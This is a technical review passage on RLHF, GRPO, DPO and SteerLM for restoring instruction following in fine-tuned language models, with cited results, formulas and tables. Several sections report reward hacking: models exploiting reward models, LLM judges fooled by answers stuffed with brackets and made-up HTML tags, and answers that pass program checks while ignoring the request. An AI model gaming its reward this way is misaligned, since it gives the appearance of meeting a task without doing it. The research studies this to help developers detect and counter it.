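InstructGPT provided evidence that RLHF can teach instruction following. Contractors preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The InstructGPT models also met explicit constraints more often, such as a limit of two paragraphs, though they still did worse when a prompt combined several constraints. Training started from a base model, so these results are about teaching instruction following for the first time rather than restoring it after further fine-tuning.

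The gain came with lower performance on some other tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. The table shows how the largest models scored with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
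| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the results when Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model to predict ordinary pretraining text during PPO, by adding γ · E[log π(x)] to the objective with γ = 27.8. This recovered most of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and translation without much effect on the contractors' preferences, but it doubled the training time. It helped little on DROP, where the SFT model was already far below GPT-3.

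Using RLHF to restore instruction following can erode the ability that the further fine-tuning added. The InstructGPT result suggests mixing some of the domain data back in during RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues found that mixing in pretraining data worked better than a stronger KL penalty, although they were protecting general abilities rather than a narrow new skill.

### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model is only an approximation of what raters want, and training eventually exploits its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model in the role of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised language models against those, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement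 learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), with d = √KL,

where KL is the divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more data both improved the gold score.

The KL penalty did not solve the problem in these experiments. Like stopping the run early, it made training settle sooner but did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings, and later work found more benefit. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, using a language model as judge. The Qwen model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty. In a similar run with a smaller model, the answers filled up with brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge.

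When RLHF is used to restore instruction following, the reward model error that training is most likely to exploit is a preference for longer answers, which Lambert lists among the known problems of RLHF. If earlier fine-tuning has left a model writing one-sentence answers, it can gain reward just by writing more. A developer should therefore track both the reward and how often the model meets constraints that a program can check during training.

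### Memory and sensitivity to settings

PPO needs four models: the language model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. If each has 7 billion parameters stored in 16 bits, their weights alone take 56 gigabytes. Training the language model and the value model takes additional memory. The reference model stays frozen, but it still processes every sampled answer in full, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes. Ouyang and colleagues saved compute by using reward and value models of 6 billion parameters even for their largest language model.

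RLHF is sensitive to β and the learning rate. In the InstructGPT experiments, contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with β = 0 and with β = 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. In PPO runs on the two smaller models without pretraining updates, training diverged at every learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶. The best β for a damaged model may well differ from published values, since those come from runs with an intact reference model.

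### GRPO and program-checked rewards

By 2025, many developers had replaced PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method. The model samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's own scores replace the value model's prediction:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

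If two of eight answers pass a test worth one point, those two each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. The rest of the update resembles PPO's, including the clipping and, in the original version, a KL penalty.

In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers in a group pass or all of them fail, because every advantage is zero (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). This matters for repair because, with eight answers per prompt, a damaged model that complies 10% of the time would fail every attempt on 43% of prompts. At 1% compliance, it would fail every attempt on 92%. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) addresses this by rewriting the instruction after the model answers, keeping only the constraints that the answer met. Giving partial credit for each constraint also helps, as does starting with easy prompts or a short round of SFT.

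The other change was to replace the reward model with a program wherever a program can check the answer. For instruction following, the reward can be the share of a prompt's constraints that the answer meets. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes 1,400 steps of this kind of training on prompts in the style of IFEval and IFBench. Such rewards need no preference labels, and they measure compliance directly instead of through a rater's overall impression. They do not extend easily to requests about style or tone. For those, according to *MDP-GRPO* (2026), developers will probably need a learned reward model or preference labels.

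Some recipes also drop the KL penalty, as *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) does in its instruction-following stage. For a damaged model, this removes the pull towards the damaged behaviour, but it also leaves nothing in the objective to protect the new skill. However, reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to cause less forgetting than SFT. The sampling problem remains, because training still starts from a model that rarely follows instructions.

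A model can exploit a program that checks its answers as easily as it can exploit a reward model. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five checkable constraints. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the judged quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

The proposed remedy, CALIF, uses the frozen reference model to estimate how well an answer suits the request, by measuring the answer's per-token likelihood given the request without the constraints. Two of the reference model's own answers, one written with the constraints and one without, set the acceptable range. An answer within the range gets a small bonus if it meets any constraint. An answer below the range gets only the program's reward, and one above it gets nothing, because very predictable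 text is often repetitive. With CALIF, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6% and quality held at 4.59.

CALIF assumes that the reference model answers plain requests well. A damaged model may not, and its terse replies would set the range. The original model would be a better reference, if the developer still has it.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* instead runs the two kinds of training in sequence. Program-checked training comes first and can lower Arena-Hard scores. A later RLHF stage with a reward model recovers them and hardly affects instruction-following scores. This order may also suit repairing a fine-tuned model, since the first stage would restore formatting and the second would restore answer quality.

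### Data, models and typical failures

How much data RLHF needs depends mostly on whether the developer has to train a reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size performed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Reusing an existing reward model avoids the need to label comparisons, but only if that model distinguishes compliant answers from ones that merely sound good.

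| | PPO with a reward model | GRPO with a reward model | GRPO with program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | preference pairs, plus prompts | preference pairs, plus prompts | prompts with checkable constraints |
| Models during training | language, reference, reward, value | language, reference, reward | language, plus a reference if there is a KL penalty |
| Typical failure | answers exploit the reward model; training diverges | answers exploit the reward model; groups with equal scores teach nothing | answers pass the check but ignore the request; groups that all fail teach nothing |

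## How does DPO learn from preference pairs without a reward model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs in a single stage, without a separate reward model. In the basic version, the model does not write any answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the same objective as RLHF, so DPO also depends on a reference model.

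### From the RLHF optimum to a loss

In the RLHF optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). RLHF starts from a reward and looks for the model that is optimal for it. Rafailov and colleagues went the other way and asked which reward would make a given model optimal. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

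The last term looks like a serious obstacle, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. However, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the term β · log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β · log[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

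Here y_w is the preferred or "chosen" answer, and y_l is the "rejected" one. DPO puts the model in training, π, in place of the unknown optimum π*, and then makes the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(m), with m = β · (log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

This is the loss for training a reward model, with β · log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. The margin between the two answers is m. They also proved that for any reward function, some language model has an implicit reward that ranks answers to each prompt in the same way, so the substitution loses no generality.

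### What an update does

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by β · σ(−m), where m is the margin. At the start of training the model is usually identical to the reference, so m is zero and σ(−m) is 0.5. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have little further effect. Pairs that it ranks incorrectly get more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model degenerated.

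The setting β determines how far the model has to move to fit the labels. If raters choose one answer 90% of the time, the margin that fits their choices is 2.2, so the gap between the two log-ratios has to reach 22 at β = 0.1 but only 2.2 at β = 1.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers a log-probability of −50. The table shows the start of training and two possible outcomes.

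| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −48 | −55 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Both fall | −53 | −60 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

In the middle row, the log-ratios are +2 and −5, so the margin is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The chosen answer has become about seven times more likely. In the last row, the log-ratios are −3 and −10. The margin and loss are the same, but the chosen answer has become about twenty times less likely.

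### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the probability of chosen answers. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever probability the chosen and rejected answers together lose goes to other answers. The displacement is benign if those other answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

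Razin and colleagues produced catastrophic cases using a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose.

They attribute this to the two answers being too similar. A language model's output layer has a vector for each token, and a DPO update favours tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning. The subtraction removes that shared part, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

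For longer answers, the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers also matters. Razin and colleagues scored each pair on this similarity, and groups of pairs with higher scores caused more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

Razin and colleagues showed the practical risk in a safety experiment. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had a judge model prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs cut the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training was meant only to teach refusal. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop.

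Repair data could have the same flaw. If a damaged model ignores a constraint 90% of the time, two answers sampled from it will both fail on 81% of prompts. A judge will still prefer one of them, perhaps for its style, and DPO will train on two similar failures. Pairs in which only one answer meets the constraint are safer. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless for that task. A developer can check for displacement by tracking the log-probability of the chosen answers as well as the loss.

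### Limiting the effect of rejected answers

The loss can approach zero if the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of how the chosen answer's probability changes. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) examined two existing remedies for this and proposed another.

One remedy adds an SFT loss on the chosen answer, weighted by α. At the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT term pushes up the chosen answer's probability at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term. Training then resembles plain SFT and can move the model far from the reference model. In Cho and colleagues' analysis, the SFT term was too weak to correct the problem when α was 0.1 or below.

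Another remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. Cho and colleagues found that the rejected answer could still dominate training.

Their own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture:

π_mix(y_l|x) = λ · π(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l|x), with λ between 0 and 1.

Even if π(y_l|x) falls to zero, the mixture stays at or above (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l|x), which limits how much suppressing the rejected answer can reduce the loss. With λ = 0.5, the two outcomes in the worked example no longer have equal losses. The loss is 0.57 when the chosen answer rises and 0.82 when both answers fall, which is above the starting loss of 0.693.

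Cho and colleagues also proved that, for a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability. This guarantee is weak for a damaged model, because a compliant answer may already have a very low reference probability.

### When DPO and RLHF part ways

DPO comes from the RLHF optimum, but the two methods can end in different places. Yang and colleagues analyse this with δ, the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. A positive δ means that the model favours the chosen answer. The RLHF optimum is

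δ* = δ_ref + (r_w − r_l)/β.

If the reference model is bad enough, δ* is still negative. DPO's margin is β · (δ − δ_ref), and its loss keeps falling as δ rises, so nothing in the loss stops training at δ*.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's derivation remains valid in both cases. Whether the targets differ also depends on the labels. If many raters judged every pair and the data kept their disagreements, the DPO loss would be lowest exactly at δ*. But most datasets have one label per pair, so DPO treats each preference as certain.

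In principle, this helps with repair, because DPO keeps pushing towards compliance where RLHF would leave the behaviour damaged. But the loss can fall while the model still prefers the non-compliant response. The damaged model in the RLHF example complies 10% of the time, so its δ_ref is −2.2. If training at β = 0.1 raises δ to −0.5, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.612, but the model still complies only 38% of the time.

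The push can also fade before δ becomes positive. It barely fades in this small example, where σ(−m) has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.45 when the two answers become equally likely. The differences are much larger with full-length answers. On a public preference dataset, Yang and colleagues found that δ_ref for Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of about 47. For a pair that starts at δ = −47, σ(−m) is below 0.01 by the time δ reaches zero, so DPO has almost stopped learning from it.

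They calculated that 45.5% of the pairs in that dataset had a negative δ*. Some of these negative values may reflect answer length rather than bad preferences. A long answer has a lower total log-probability than a short one, even in a model that usually writes long answers, because there are so many different long answers it could write.

Yang and colleagues then deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and ran DPO on the rest. This gave length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates between 15.5% and 17.2%. Their modified loss, constrained preference optimisation, subtracts a positive amount from the margin, which keeps the training updates strong for longer. It reached 24.3% to 27.6% from the same starting points. This is one of the few tests of DPO on a deliberately damaged model, but it compares two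 losses and does not measure how much of the damage either one repaired.

Using the original model as the reference would also strengthen the push toward compliance. Suppose the original model complied 90% of the time, so δ_ref is +2.2. The damaged model starts with a margin of −0.44 and a loss of 0.94, and the loss falls to 0.693 only when compliance is back at 90%. As in RLHF, this choice would also work against keeping the new skill.

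A short round of SFT before DPO is another option. Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the chosen answers to create a reference model when the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), which covers more than 300 training runs with low-rank adapters, supports a similar order. DPO worked better than SFT on models that could already follow instructions, while SFT generally worked better on pretrained models. A badly damaged model may be closer to a pretrained one.

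### Turning ratings into pairs

Many preference datasets start as ratings of single answers. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a large dataset of this kind, built for a family of open models from Switzerland. They had 24 models answer each prompt, and a judge model rated every answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They weighted the five possible ratings by the judge's probabilities, so an answer with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 scored 4.4. The answer with the highest average over the four qualities became the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer.

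This produced 245,898 pairs, with an average score of 4.90 for chosen answers and 1.13 for rejected ones. Such wide gaps make the labels more reliable and reduce the chance that the two answers are similar enough to cause displacement. But DPO uses only the ranking of the two answers, so a pair scored 5 and 1 gets the same label as one scored 5 and 4.

Ratings of this kind are a poor guide to exact compliance. The four scores were so strongly correlated that they were almost a single measure of quality. Xu and colleagues also tested the judge on cases where the better answer was known. With the rubric for instruction following, it ranked the better answer first in only 40.6% of the cases about precise instructions, compared with 76% or more in each of the other five categories. When a program can check a constraint, a developer would do better to build preference pairs from the program's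 results.

Preference pairs that suit one model may harm another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated how much each pair would help a particular model on held-out preferences. Training on the third of the pairs with the lowest estimates made the model worse on new pairs, while training on the highest third led to overfitting. The middle third worked best. A selection rule based on this finding used 50% to 64% of the pairs and gave better results than training on all of them. A developer who selected pairs for the original model may therefore need to select them again after further fine-tuning has damaged it.

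### Offline, self-sampled and iterative DPO

The versions of DPO differ in who writes the answers and when.

| Version | Source of the answers |
|---|---|
| Offline, borrowed pairs | people or other models, before training |
| Offline, self-sampled | the model itself, once before training |
| Iterative | the model itself, again after each pass through the data |
| Semi-online | the model itself, with a fresh copy every few updates |
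| Online | the current model, at every update |

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline, semi-online and online DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A reward model scored sampled answers to 1,000 prompts from real users, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair. The original model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 27.3%. Offline DPO raised it to 53.2%, semi-online DPO to 81.6%, and online DPO to 83.1%. The semi-online version sampled from a copy of the model that was refreshed every ten updates. The offline answers also came from the model itself, so the large gap between offline DPO and the other two must come from continuing to sample as the model changes.

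Sampling new responses during training may also reduce displacement. In online and semi-online runs on mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the probability of chosen answers did not fall much without an SFT term, and that adding one did not help.

These versions lose some of DPO's simplicity because a reward model or judge has to score new answers during training. The language model can then exploit that scorer, as in RLHF. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found that offline DPO improved on the baseline while online DPO stayed close to it. The paper attributes this to online training amplifying the reward model's biases. A fixed dataset limits this problem because the reward model scores the answers only once.

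Online DPO also learns little if all the model's own answers are poor. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model is a useful test because earlier reinforcement learning had cut its average answer from 367 tokens to 253. Online DPO left the average at 231. Offline DPO, on pairs written by the 24 other models, raised it to 501 and increased the chat score from 19.5 to 39.5, but the average score on instruction-following benchmarks fell from 88.5 to 84.1. Online DPO kept that score at 88.5. Xu and colleagues therefore ran offline DPO first and online DPO second. A damaged model that gives terse answers may need the same sequence, so that it learns from other models' fuller answers before training on its own.

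### Length bias and sensitivity to settings

DPO adds up log-probabilities over the tokens in an answer, so the same change per token has a larger effect on a longer answer. An average rise of 0.02 per token adds 6 to the log-probability of a 300-token answer but only 0.4 to that of a 20-token answer. If the chosen answers also tend to be longer, the model can reduce its loss by writing more on every prompt. That would help a terse model at first, then cause it to break word limits.

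Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, so it needs a much larger β. For a 250-token answer, a normalised β of 25 is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1. In Xu and colleagues' tests on the earlier Apertus 1.0 8B model, the best normalised run improved the average benchmark score by 5.5 points, compared with 4.1 for the best of 60 runs with the standard loss.

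Those 60 runs also show why one test is not enough to choose the settings. In the three below, only β differed.

| | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 60.1 | 5.1 |
| β = 0.1 | 63.2 | 32.5 |
| β = 0.05 | 58.0 | 37.7 |
| β = 0.01 | 56.7 | 44.4 |

Allowing the model to move further from the reference model raised its AlpacaEval scores but lowered its IFEval scores, eventually below their starting point. Choosing by AlpacaEval alone would have meant picking the worst of the three at meeting constraints.

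DPO also needs a low learning rate. Nine of the ten best runs used 5 × 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶, whereas Xu and colleagues used 8 × 10⁻⁵ in their SFT experiments. Good settings may not work for a larger model. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best for online DPO at 8 billion parameters, but on the earlier 70-billion-parameter Apertus it shortened answers from 280 to 160 tokens and cut the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. Lowering the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and raising β avoided the drop in the coding score.

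Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge without warning. They responded by increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus epsilon. When gradients are close to zero, noise can produce full-sized updates if epsilon is tiny, and a larger epsilon shrinks those updates.

### Data, models and typical failures

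Offline DPO needs only preference pairs and two models, the one being trained and a reference model. Because the pairs are fixed, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and then remove that model from memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that leaves 14 gigabytes of weights in memory, a quarter of what PPO needs. Online DPO takes more compute. For the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, it used 16 nodes for training and another 8 for the judge, and finished in under 12 hours.

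The amount of data ranges from Lanchantin and colleagues' 1,000 prompts to the quarter of a million pairs for Apertus. Both datasets were used to improve models rather than repair them after further fine-tuning, so neither figure shows how much data a repair would need.

| | Offline DPO | Iterative or online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | preference pairs | prompts, plus a way to rate new answers |
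| Models during training | language, plus a reference or its saved log-probabilities | language, reference, and usually a reward model or judge |
| Typical failure | chosen answers become less likely; the model stays close to a bad reference | answers exploit the rater; length drifts; training diverges |

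## How does SteerLM train a model on quality scores?

SteerLM adds each answer's quality scores to its prompt, then trains the model on these examples with supervised fine-tuning. When using the trained model, the developer writes high scores into the prompt, and the model should produce the kind of answer that receives such scores. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to RLHF.

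### The four steps

Training starts with an attribute prediction model, which rates answers like the reward model in RLHF but gives each answer several scores instead of one. Dong and colleagues trained it on Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human ratings for each answer. They kept seven of the 13 rated attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and rescaled each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. The predictor was a language model that took a prompt and an answer as input and output the scores as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

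In step two, the predictor labels a larger dataset. It scored about 349,000 conversations from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset without attribute ratings. Its scores also replaced the human ratings in Open Assistant, because some raters were stricter than others and the predictor applies one standard throughout.

Step three is SFT with the scores in the prompt. For a prompt x, scores v and an answer y, the loss is

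L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, v, y_<t),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The scores stand between the prompt and the answer, and the model is not trained to predict them.

In the optional fourth step, the model answers the training prompts with the requested quality set to 9, the predictor scores the answers, and a second round of SFT trains the model on them. This round labels each answer with the score it received, so an answer requested at 9 but scored 5 becomes an example of quality 5.

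Dong and colleagues measured what each part contributed to a 43-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 prompts, and the table gives the total score as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on Open Assistant without scores | 79.7% |
| Human scores in the prompt | 96.2% |
| Extra training on 3,400 top-rated answers | 98.1% |
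| Predicted scores instead of human ones | 102.7% |
| HH-RLHF and a small dataset about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| Step four | 104.2% |

Most of the gain came from adding scores to conversations the model was already training on. Some of the gain may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers, since the final model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's. Step four improved results so little that later versions often leave it out.

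### A labelled example

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings from 0 to 4 for each of five attributes that relate more directly to whether an answer is useful.

| Attribute | What the raters judged |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | how useful the answer is overall |
| Correctness | whether it is accurate and covers everything the prompt requires |
| Coherence | whether it is clear and consistent |
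| Complexity | how much education or expertise the language reflects |
| Verbosity | how wordy it is, given what the prompt calls for |

About 200 raters in the United States scored 37,120 answers, rating each one separately from other answers to the same prompt. In one example from their guidelines, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences. The table shows three answers and the label each would have in SteerLM training.

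| Answer | Label before the answer |
|---|---|
| Copies the first sentence of the passage and stops | helpfulness:0,correctness:1,coherence:4,complexity:1,verbosity:1 |
| Two sentences, on the risk to eyes and on why screens emit more blue light | helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:3,verbosity:2 |
| Two sentences with the same main points in simpler language | helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:2,verbosity:2 |

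The first answer breaks the prompt's constraint but still gets full marks for coherence. No attribute measures compliance separately, because the guidelines treat it as part of helpfulness and correctness. A predictor trained on these ratings could therefore give high scores to a good answer that slightly exceeds a word limit. SteerLM can use scores from any source, so a developer could add a sixth, calculated by a program, for the share of constraints that the answer meets.

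The HelpSteer experiments used the human ratings only to train the predictor, together with the ratings from Open Assistant. The predictor then labelled the Open Assistant conversations for SFT.

When using the trained model, the developer supplies the label, which lists the scores the answer should have. NVIDIA's tutorial *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method* requests 4 for all five HelpSteer attributes and for Open Assistant's quality score, and 0 for toxicity, humour and creativity. The best scores to request depend on the data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) got better results in *HelpSteer2* by requesting 2 for complexity and verbosity, with a later dataset whose answers were about three times as long. Requesting high verbosity for every prompt to correct a terse model could work against prompts that ask for a single word.

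### What follows from an ordinary SFT loss

SteerLM keeps bad answers in the training data and teaches the model to produce them when its input includes a low score, whereas DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers. To repair a model damaged by further fine-tuning, developers could use its terse replies as low-scoring examples and the original model's answers to the same prompts as high-scoring ones. If the model does not learn to use the scores, it may learn to write bad answers even when given a high score.

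The method also needs no preference pairs, so a prompt with only one answer is still usable. Dong and colleagues estimated that ratings for SteerLM cost about a tenth as much to collect as comparisons for RLHF. They counted 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt for RLHF. This probably overstates the difference, because the InstructGPT contractors ranked all the answers to a prompt together.

Independent ratings were also noisy. In the first round of annotation for HelpSteer2, raters' agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 (weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). Wang and colleagues then clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and discarded answers on which raters still disagreed, which raised agreement to 0.791. At least three raters scored each answer, and they scored two answers to the same prompt one after the other. The final set of 21,362 rated answers required about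 1,000 raters, and the project discarded about half of all annotations.

Absolute scores can be compared across prompts, which SteerLM needs because a requested 4 has to mean roughly the same thing everywhere. A reward model trained on pairs learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so a score of 4 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 4 on another.

SteerLM's loss has no term that keeps the model close to a reference model. This helps with a badly damaged model, because SFT can raise the probability of a compliant answer however low it was. But the loss also does nothing to preserve the skill that the further fine-tuning added. The answers in step three usually come from people or other models, and in experiments by Shi and colleagues, training on such answers caused more forgetting than training on the model's own. Dong and colleagues trained from base models,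 so they had no earlier fine-tuning to preserve. To keep the added skill during a repair, a developer would probably need to mix in domain data or add a KL penalty.

### Why the model may ignore the requested scores

The SFT loss measures how well the model predicts the given answer, not whether a new answer would earn the requested scores. The quality label lowers the loss only if it carries information about the next token that the prompt and preceding text do not. At the start of an answer, the label can help the model predict whether the reply will be one line or a full answer. Halfway through a careless answer, the model can already infer the quality from the text, so the label adds little.

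*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this limit mathematically for labels that describe the content of a text. A label can reduce the loss by at most the mutual information between the label and the text, given the context. If every answer to a certain kind of prompt in the training data is good, the label is predictable from the prompt, so using it does not reduce the loss. Repair data should therefore include both good and bad answers to the same prompts.

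A second problem is that top scores are rare. In HelpSteer, the average complexity rating was 1.44 with a standard deviation of 0.82, so a score of 4 is about three standard deviations above the average. The model was trained on few answers with that score, so it has to extrapolate when asked for one.

The labels change the output more for some attributes than for others. The first two rows below come from HelpSteer and the last from the original SteerLM model.

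| Attribute raised | Measure | Low request | High request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | average length in characters | 422 | 1,125 |
| Complexity | US school grade needed to read the answer | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Toxicity | average score from a toxicity classifier, 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.104 |

Verbosity works well, probably because length is easy to learn. Complexity and toxicity move in the right direction, but not by much.

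A score can also override the instruction. When Dong and colleagues asked their model to tell a joke with humour set to 6 or lower, it replied that it did not know any. Their standard humour setting was 0. A developer who repairs a model with SteerLM should therefore test the model with the exact scores planned for deployment.

### SteerLM 2.0

HelpSteer2 introduced SteerLM 2.0 to make answers match the requested scores more closely. It starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the ideal probability of an answer y when the developer requests scores a:

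P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x).

Here P(y | x) is the prior, the probability that an ordinary SFT model gives answer y to prompt x when no scores are requested. P(a | x, y) is the probability that the answer earns the requested scores a. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the developer requests the top score.

| Answer | Prior | Chance of top score | Product | Target probability |
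|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each by that sum gives the target probabilities. Answer C is the most likely to earn a top score, but B gets a higher target probability because C was rare under the prior. An answer drawn from the target distribution earns the top score 54% of the time, up from 30% under the prior.

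The predictor in HelpSteer2 outputs a single number for each attribute, so Wang and colleagues use a Beta distribution to convert it into probabilities for the five possible ratings. The distribution's mean is the predicted score, and its standard deviation is 0.4 points in the middle of the scale.

A SteerLM model, Q′, then writes ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Each answer gets the weight

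wᵢ = P(a | x, yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x).

The division corrects for answers that Q′ writes too often. Training compares each answer's share of the total weight with its share under the model being trained, and raises the answer's probability if its share of the weight is larger. Suppose Q′ gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and each appears once in the sample. Their weights are 0.15, 0.375 and 0.45, which are 15%, 38% and 46% of the total. Each answer starts training with a share of one third under the model, so A becomes less likely while B and C become more likely, whereas ordinary SFT would make all three more likely.

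Wang and colleagues ran this procedure twice, always requesting scores of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The training therefore aimed to produce good answers in general rather than answers across the whole range of scores. It raised an intact model's MT-Bench score only from 8.17 to 8.28.

When repairing a model, using the damaged version as the prior in this formula causes the same problem as using it as the reference model in RLHF. The formula has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with the prior in place of the reference model and log P(a | x, y) in place of the reward divided by β. Suppose the damaged model complies 10% of the time and otherwise gives terse answers, and that 90% of compliant answers and 10% of terse ones would earn the top score. With the damaged model as the prior, the target is 50% compliance. If the prior is instead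 the original model, which complies 90% of the time, the target is 99%.

### A variant that drifted from its starting model

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) compares a variant of SteerLM with the paper's own method, ALT, which labels answers with phrases instead of numbers. Both methods started from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that had already been through SFT. In each round, the model answered a new batch of prompts, GPT-3.5 sorted the answers into four categories from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful", and the model trained on the labelled answers. ALT used the category names as labels, while the SteerLM variant used strings such as "harmful:0,helpful:2".

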